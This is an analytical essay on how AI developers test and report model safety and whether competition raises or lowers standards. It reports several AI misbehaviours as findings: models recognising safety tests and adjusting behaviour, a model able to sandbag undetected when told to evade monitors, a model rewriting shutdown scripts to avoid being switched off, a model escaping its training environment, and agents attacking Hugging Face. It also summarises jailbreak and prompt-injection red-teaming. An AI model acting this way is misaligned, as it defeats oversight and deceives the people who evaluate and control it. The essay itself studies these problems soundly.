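Publication dates can differ by much more than the two days here. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, and that critics saw this as a breach of Google's public commitments. Published results can also change. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly.

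Even one company's cards are hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with newer ones, because its tests, graders and policies change. It partly solves this by running the new tests on older models, but it can't run them on a competitor's unreleased or restricted model.

### How ten attempts turn 12% into 72%

The number of attempts alone can make equally safe models look very different. In earlier sections, one developer's red team still got help with a cyberattack in 12% of attempts. Suppose that developer, A, has a competitor, B, whose model is exactly as safe. Both companies use the same 1,000 harmful requests, and every attempt has a 12% chance of getting past the safeguards, regardless of earlier attempts.

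A's testers try each request once. About 120 of them succeed, so A reports a failure rate of 12%.

B's testers try each request up to ten times and record a failure if any attempt succeeds. The safeguards have an 88% chance of holding against one attempt, so their chance of holding against all ten is

0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.

B's model fails at least once on 72% of requests, so B reports a failure rate of 72%. B's model looks six times worse than A's, although the two are equally safe.

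B could look worse even if its model were safer. If B cut its failure rate to 6% per attempt, ten attempts would still succeed against 46% of requests. B would then report a figure almost four times as high as A's for a model that fails half as often per attempt. Unless readers check the number of attempts, a company that tests more persistently will look less safe for doing so.

Knowing the number of attempts isn't always enough to convert one figure into the other. Suppose 120 of the requests always get through and the other 880 never do. Ten attempts would then get no more requests through than one, and B would also report 12%. Companies can avoid this problem by publishing results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's chart for a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, shows success rates for 1, 10 and 15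 attempts. With 15 attempts, the estimated rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another test in the same card shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the measure used. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%. Astra therefore looks one and a half times as capable on the first measure and more than twice as capable on the second. Anthropic added CyScenarioBench to its own card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, so readers comparing the companies on this benchmark need to check which measure each one used.

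### Common reporting standards

The Paris Call's signatories have not yet agreed on the standard format they promised, so outside reviewers have had to devise their own. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which abilities each company tested, how it set up the tests and what it compared the model with.

The differences were large in the institute's July 2025 edition. For tests related to biological and other weapons, some companies gave numerical results and compared their models with human experts and other AI models. Meta reported red-teaming and expert-designed tests but gave no details or numbers. Red-team results are also scarce. Wang and colleagues credited only two of sixteen companies with publishing them.

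A good standard would also require companies to say what result would have changed their decision. Anthropic judged that its November model did not reach the higher of its two thresholds for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, agreed but asked how much higher the scores would have had to be to change that judgment. If a company doesn't say this before testing, it can decide after every test that the result fell short of the threshold.

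OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps somewhat by separating the tests that inform the company's decision about the Critical cyber threshold from those reported only for information. Setting the threshold is harder. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds can be difficult.

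A reporting standard that required Anthropic and OpenAI to state how many attempts they allowed, as both already do for ExploitBench, would still leave their results hard to compare. A testing standard that required both to allow the same number would do more for competition, but companies would probably resist it if they thought the common test suited a rival's model better.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

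Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing each other's models directly. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in June and July 2025, using their internal alignment tests. They published their findings simultaneously in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other special access to their models with relaxed safety filters, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The models were already public, so neither company learned much about the other's upcoming releases.

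Each company's models did better on some measures. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to a summary of Anthropic's findings, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models, however, were often sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

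In tests of scheming, where a model pursues a goal by deceiving people, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports an average rate below 25%. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so that figure doesn't estimate how often the models scheme in ordinary use.

The exercise shows that rivals can find faults in each other's models and publish them without a law requiring it. This is closer to competing to be safer than anything the pledges require. The exercise was also unusually fair, because Anthropic reported that a competitor's model had outperformed its own.

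But the exercise left out the risks that developers most need to compare, which come from what a model can do. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025), OpenAI said the tests were mainly meant to study "model propensities for harmful action", or what models tend to do. The tests could show that GPT-4.1 would answer a question about weapons, but not whether its answer would have helped an expert build one.

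Because the filters were relaxed, the results also didn't measure the safety of the products that customers used. The two companies' tests didn't combine into a single ranking either. For instance, o4-mini was among the models more likely to help with misuse, but ETCentric lists it among those that resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Each company presumably also knew its own models and tests better than its competitor's.

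The cooperation was fragile too. Briefly reports that Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's access after a dispute over terms of use. Neither company appears to have published a second round, and no third developer has publicly joined. Some cooperation continues, as researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped a team at Berkeley develop ExploitGym, a test that the three companies run separately. But a shared benchmark doesn't give one developer access to a version of another's model without safeguards, which was the most valuable part of the 2025 exercise.

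### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, an assumption that is becoming less safe. Neo Research, a Singapore lab that evaluates AI safety, studied this problem in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes the lab's June 2026 findings.

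Neo Research used a well-known test, developed by Anthropic, that puts a model in a fictional situation threatening its goals or continued operation to see whether it will do something harmful. The researchers looked for evaluation awareness, that is, whether the models recognised that they were being tested. In a few months, Chinese models had gone from showing almost no awareness to showing nearly as much as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its situation was probably fictional.

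*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness. Chow reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

Suppose these scores are the share of tests that a model recognises. Suppose also that two models would each behave harmfully in 20% of real situations of this kind, but never when they recognise a test. The model that recognises 60% of tests would behave harmfully in 8% of all tests, and the one that recognises 80% would do so in 4%. The second model would look twice as safe because it recognised more tests.

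The same arithmetic can make models appear safer when they are not. If a developer's models went from recognising no tests to recognising 60% of them, their measured rate of harm would fall from 20% to 8% without any change in how they treated real users. A competitor might then work hard to match this apparent improvement.

This is a worst case, because a model can recognise a test and still behave normally. Constantin reports that the Chinese models adjusted their behaviour, while Chow describes early signs and fears about what could follow. The test is also quite easy to recognise, because it is well known and its scenarios are unusual. A model might be worse at recognising a test that looks like ordinary programming work.

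Clement Neo, the lab's founder, pointed out that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model in use. Having competitors repeat a test doesn't solve this, because the model may again recognise that it is being tested, and competitors could wrongly treat the same misleading result as confirmed.

Awareness can also distort tests of ability. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught when instructed to evade monitors. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this unprompted in ordinary use, but a low score on a dangerous ability is less reassuring if the model can fake it. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic also considered some weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor than earlier ones.

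### Proof that others can repeat

Dong argues that China and the United States each have reason to distrust the other's current approach, and wants repeatable third-party tests to back up safety claims. Chinese officials see American evaluations as tied to the interests of the companies whose closed models are being tested. A Chinese pledge that outsiders can't verify does little to reassure American officials.

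Dong proposes copying Cold War arms control, which relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections because the two sides did not trust each other. For AI, this could include records that reveal tampering and show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let a company prove some facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights. Dong admits that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and concludes that verification has to be continuous rather than a single certificate.

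One objection is that publishing everything needed to repeat a test can help attackers. OpenAI's tests found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI withheld the product names, detailed configurations and attack methods because some systems might still be unpatched. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, but has shared them with selected outsiders for feedback. OpenAI seems right to withhold these details from the public.

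But the objection doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the model version or whether safeguards were on. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that testers tried each request ten times, and a rival developer can't interpret the result without that number.

A harder problem is that publishing a test can make its results unreliable. OpenAI suspects that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is inflated because the model had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a private version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Its results are better evidence of what Astra can do, but competitors can't repeat the test.

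An outside group could get around this by keeping its test private and running it the same way on every developer's models. Rivals could then compare results without seeing the questions. But they would have to trust the group, and Dong's account suggests that Chinese and American companies would struggle to agree on one.

### Who checks developers in practice

Apart from the 2025 exercise, developers mostly rely on the test results their rivals report. Anthropic's practice is probably typical. In its September card, the figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. If a competitor had overstated its safety, this method would repeat the error.

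Outside evaluators can do more, particularly if they publish their own findings. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic decided that its new model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to dispute that decision. His criticism appeared two days after the model's launch, too late to affect the decision, though it could influence Anthropic's next one.

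Evaluators are harder to hold to account if nobody knows who they are. Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named the outside testers of Gemini 3, because named testers could at least confirm the basic facts in Google's report.

Government institutes can get access that rivals can't. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled tests, as Dong recounts. In December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes how OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards off, attacked a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in.

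GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). This comparison is much cleaner than the ExploitBench figures because one tester ran the same test on all three models, but it covers only OpenAI's models. The test was also easier than a real attack, since no security team was watching and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

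The published response mainly concerned potential victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). By then GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months. In China, CAICT also tests several companies' models under the same conditions but leaves out most of their names.

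Customers have forced at least one quick change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its *System Card* disclosed that the model would give less effective help to people developing frontier models, without showing users when this happened. After an angry reaction, Anthropic made the restriction visible within two days. The *System Card* (2026) has a changelog entry from 11 June about the earlier description.

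That episode shows that people read system cards and that a company will respond to their complaints. But users had a strong reason to complain because the restriction affected their own work. They have less reason to complain about a weak test for biological weapons, since most will never ask about such weapons. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hoped their joint tests would help businesses choose between models, but there is no clear sign that a large customer switched because of them. Anthropic also published comments from customers who had tested Fable 5 themselves before launch, but these are less useful as a check because a company can choose which comments to publish.

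Employees know about tests that a company rushed, dropped or never published. In 2024, OpenAI employees told reporters that the company had hurried the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. A competitor could not have learned this by comparing system cards, even if both companies had described their methods carefully. But employees who speak out may risk their jobs, and outsiders often can't check what they say.

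## The order of events: where companies followed a rival up or down

Outsiders can usually tell when a company changed its policy, though they often can't tell how well it tested its model. If companies raise their standards because a rival did, we should see one company move first and others follow.

The order alone is weak evidence that one company followed the other, because both may be reacting to the same accident or new law. The evidence is stronger if the follower named the rival's example as a reason, if the change delayed it, cost it money or made its product worse, and if it kept to the change when a rival did not. The last test is the most demanding, because a careful company loses most when its rivals are careless, as in the two-developer game. A company that lowers its standards usually saves money, so in those cases the main evidence is whether it gave a rival as its reason.

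In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how recruiting leads companies to follow each other. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. His account is plausible because good researchers are scarce. But the process leaves almost no public record, and Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that it works.

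### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company promised to tighten its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and most of the Seoul signatories published their own frameworks by the February 2025 deadline or soon after.

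The contents also suggest that OpenAI imitated Anthropic. Both companies linked levels of dangerous ability to the safeguards a model needs, although OpenAI drew up its own scale.

But governments were also encouraging such policies. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and recommended policies of this type. OpenAI announced that October that it was working on one. METR, then under a different name, was also promoting the idea. So Anthropic was probably the first company to adopt a policy that several others were already considering, and its example may have led them to act sooner.

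The Seoul pledge seems to have influenced the later companies more than Anthropic's example did. In the year after Anthropic published its policy, only four other developers published one. Seven more, which could have copied Anthropic earlier, published theirs in the months around the Seoul deadline.

Publishing a framework also requires little of a company until a model reaches a threshold and the company has to act. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July, as did Google with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. These safeguards use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. xAI released Grok 4 in the same period without a safety report, and neither OpenAI nor Google responded by removing its own safeguards.

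This is a better sign of upward competition than the documents themselves, but it isn't conclusive. The three companies' models were reaching the same level of ability at about the same time, so each company may have been following its own rules rather than responding to a rival. It is also hard to know how well they followed those rules. The *Second key update* (2025) to the *International AI Safety Report* found that implementation of the frameworks can be mixed and that outsiders struggle to verify it.

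### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account in English. The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological dangers
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself.

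DeepSeek will test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The difference between ability and tendency matters most for deception, since a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so.

People can use DeepSeek's models through its website and programming interface, or download the weights. The policy requires separate approval for each, so DeepSeek could put a model on its website and still withhold the weights. The filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers don't come with a download, so before publishing the weights, it will switch the filters off and retest the model in all four areas.

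DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. TechNode explains in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) that DeepSeek does this separately for each area of risk, because a model with an average overall score may still be the best at cyberattacks.

| Tier | How the model compares in an area of risk | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
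|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Complete its standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | Analyse the risk against its red lines, add safeguards, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | Show in internal records that the remaining risk is safely below its red lines, and get the committee's approval |

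If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the members come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. Some of the people judging a release will therefore have worked on the product, but DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases.

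DeepSeek will state in future model cards which risks it assessed and why it published the model. But it relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish its full analysis of how far an L3 model is from a red line. A rival would learn that the committee was satisfied but would not get a figure to beat.

#### A yardstick that rivals can move

The tiers depend on other companies' models, so DeepSeek's rules can loosen without any decision by DeepSeek. Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that produces working attack code in 30% of attempts. The best open-weight model manages 25% and the best closed one 45%, so DeepSeek's model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. Three months later, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that manages 35%. DeepSeek's model is now in L1, and DeepSeek can release it after a standard assessment, although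 it is as dangerous as before.

A reasonable argument for this is that a slightly worse tool for cyberattacks adds little danger if anyone can already download a better one. But if every developer used the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

The rule can also make DeepSeek more cautious when its rivals become more cautious. If competitors stop publishing the weights of their best models, the open-weight yardstick stays the same, and DeepSeek's next model reaches L2 sooner.

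#### Was DeepSeek following anyone?

DeepSeek had signed the Chinese Commitment, which doesn't require a framework, so it has gone further than it pledged. So far this has probably required little of it. A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the dangerous abilities of DeepSeek's August model were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area tested. By that measure, the model would have been in L1.

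DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance for that assessment and had no say over the findings, some of which were unflattering. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia AI urges caution about such figures because the model often detected that it was being tested. If DeepSeek had only wanted good publicity, it would have had little reason to commission a report it couldn't edit.

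Law is a strong alternative explanation for the policy. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", and the four areas closely match the list in its accompanying code of practice. Chinese officials have also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

DeepSeek may also want to protect its right to publish weights. Its summary begins by defending open weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes long-running speculation that Beijing will force developers to keep their models closed. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control. A company that depends on open weights has good reason to show that it can manage the risks before the government does so itself.

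There is less evidence that DeepSeek was responding to a competitor. The red-line categories in its risk management policy draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, neither of which competes with it for customers. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, discusses the policy alongside recent steps by OpenAI and Anthropic, but says it is not yet clear whether companies will enforce such promises when they conflict with profit.

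### Moonshot weakens its own model

Moonshot, which was not among the first signatories of the Chinese Commitment, made a more visible sacrifice six weeks earlier. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test. This approach suits an open-weight model because downloaded copies lack the knowledge too. Someone with enough skill and data could train it back in, but that takes more effort than switching off a filter.

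OpenAI did this before Moonshot, filtering material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. There is no sign that Moonshot credited OpenAI. Moonshot's model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of this dangerous ability but did not reverse it.

Other Chinese developers acted around the same time. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, the first from a large Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Zhipu carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba kept the stronger version of its new flagship model closed.

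This cluster looks like the closest thing to upward competition in China since the signing. But it came soon after Beijing published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, which added loss of control to the risks it covers. Companies that expect a law tend to prepare for it at the same time. Alibaba's decision also has a commercial explanation, because a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can run.

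Moonshot took part without signing the pledge, which suggests that the pledge was not the main cause. If signing had made the difference, signatories should have moved further than Moonshot did, but Moonshot is the only one of these companies known to have made its model score worse.

### Late and missing system cards in 2025

Companies also appeared to follow each other in publishing safety documentation late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

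None of the three companies gave a rival's silence as its reason. Google described its first release as experimental, and OpenAI argued that its model did not meet the definition of a frontier model. Both had signed the White House commitments of 2023. The July text of those commitments sets no deadline for reports and covers only models beyond the current frontier, so the two excuses fitted gaps in the pledge quite well. xAI had not signed that pledge, but it had signed the Seoul commitments.

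Haste explains these cases at least as well as imitation does, because all three companies were releasing models quickly and writing a safety report takes time. The lapses also did not become standard practice. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4, and OpenAI did not follow xAI's very recent example when it launched GPT-5 that August. It published a system card the same day.

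### Clauses that react to rivals

Safety frameworks contain clearer evidence of downward pressure, because several companies have written their competitors' behaviour into them.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a note to its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 update that it might adopt the framework's measures only if other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

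OpenAI attached conditions. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. That last condition could still allow a large drop in protection. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of harmful requests and the competitor's stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its own to 75% and still meet the condition.

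These clauses have the same justification as DeepSeek's tiers. Their weakness is that the company that would benefit from looser rules also decides whether its competitor's safeguards are comparable. For several weeks after Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside Google could have made that comparison, because Google had not published a report.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its earlier promise to pause with the weaker commitment described above. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said at the time that it made little sense for one company to make promises alone if competitors were racing ahead. The company most closely associated with the idea of a race to the top was openly saying that competition had lowered a standard.

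Anthropic has also loosened its policy without blaming competitors. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders it had to protect its model weights from. So pressure from rivals can't explain every retreat, and some rules turn out to be hard to meet once they apply.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic then both slowed down, although no public pledge required either to do so. The main events were:

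- July: AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions of its own.
- 18 August: OpenAI announced that it had paused some training.
- Mid-September: Amodei called for the industry to slow down.
- Late September: OpenAI paused training again.
- 30 November: Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model.

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it began the first pause because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks, it stopped training its newest models with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI estimated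 that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

The pause did not delay OpenAI's next product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI published Astra's system card sixteen days later.

The second pause also followed trouble with OpenAI's own models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links it to an incident on 20 September, when an internal model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filters. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that in one case they found keys to Department of Education data but retrieved only public information. OpenAI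 said it would not resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses.

Fear of the models explains both pauses better than competition does. Both came before the White House accord of 29 September, so the accord can't have caused them. 刘 also records two cynical explanations, that pausing for safety had become a fashionable kind of marketing and that it could serve as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule out the second. The marketing explanation is less convincing for OpenAI, which had to admit embarrassing failures to explain the pauses when its investors were already disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic.

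Anthropic's delay is the more interesting case because Amodei said no particular incident prompted it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company delayed training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic moved the start from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, and it wants other companies to do the same, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

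Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI had, but Amodei pointed to OpenAI's accident rather than its pause. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". A rival's failure can also lead developers to raise their standards, but this is different from matching a rival that has raised its own.

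Commercial interest may also have played a part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a general slowdown. The leader gains if everyone slows equally. Anthropic also announced its delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion and made a six-week delay easier to afford. But a delay that rivals don't match shrinks a company's lead, so self-interest explains the call for a general slowdown better than it explains Anthropic going first.

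Amodei's other offer in September was to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like that of employees. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Two weeks after his essay, six companies promised the White House to bring in external auditors, though the reported terms don't include that kind of access. Amodei had asked governments to require the practice of other companies rather than relying on competition to spread it.

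### An argument over a shared limit

In late November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a point at which they would all stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Roughly, a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

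The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's models on the company's private code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects models to gain further major abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they have better ways to monitor AI behaviour.

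The companies' figures are not comparable, however. Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 7 on the same line of code. If the first divides the line into 10 pieces and the second into 14, their losses per piece are 0.70 and 0.50. The second model would seem to have passed a limit that the first had only just reached. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same hidden text, but someone they all trust would have to keep that text.

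On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and raised a deeper objection, that perplexity doesn't measure the later stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference comes from that later training. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit and put its computing power into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He also called for evaluators inside the companies, while The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in OpenAI's proposals.

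This exchange is the closest recent case to what upward competition should produce. OpenAI published a measure it had kept private since at least 2019, and twelve days later a competitor published its own figures in direct response. But the figures measure the models' capability, not their safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of openness can make a race more dangerous. A common limit would be an agreement to stop together, which needs negotiation more than rivalry. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that Altman had taken staff through three proposals the industry was discussing, and expected agreement to be difficult.

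### Which cases pass the test

| Change | Named a rival's example? | Bore a cost? | Kept to it when a rival did not? | Other likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, 2023–2025 | Not clearly | Little to publish, more to apply | Partly; some companies later loosened theirs | British government's request, Seoul deadline |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Not known to have | Yes, a lower hacking score | Too early to tell | Government pressure, fear of misuse |
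| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Not known to have | Little so far | Too early to tell | European and Chinese law, protecting open weights |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | No, its own incidents | Yes, by its own account | Partly; some training resumed after two weeks | Fear of the models, a poor training run |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No, a rival's accident | Yes, at least six weeks | Too early to tell | Fear of the models, commercial interest |
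| Anthropic's loss figures, December 2026 | Yes | Some private information | Too early to tell | Influence over a future limit |
| Late or missing system cards, 2025 | No | No, it saved time | Does not apply | Haste |
| Clauses that react to rivals, 2024–2025 | Yes, as a reason to loosen | No | Does not apply | Little benefit from acting alone |
| Anthropic's weaker promise to pause, 2026 | Yes, as a reason to loosen | No | Does not apply | A rule that was hard to meet |

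No upward case passes all three parts. Companies name their rivals most clearly when they explain why they might do less.

The test is somewhat biased against finding upward competition, though. A company has reason to blame its competitors when it lowers its standards, but would rather take the credit when it raises them. A developer that adopted a practice because it was losing recruits to Anthropic, as Amodei describes, would be unlikely to say so. The test's other two parts depend less on what companies admit, and the third can soon be applied to Anthropic's delay. If OpenAI or Google trains a stronger model before January and Anthropic still waits, Anthropic will have kept to a costly change that its rivals did not make.

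## Laws, regulators and lawsuits as means of enforcement

The pledges themselves set no penalty for a company that breaks them. But a promise can become legally enforceable if legislators copy it into a statute, a regulator treats breaking it as deceiving consumers, or a contract or official code refers to it. For example, a hospital's contract with a developer could require the developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and the hospital could sue if the developer didn't.

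### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to require safety frameworks by law. The governor signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks standard practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

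Unlike the pledges, SB 53 also sets a deadline. By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If SB 53 had been in force in early 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would probably have broken the law by publishing the model card late.

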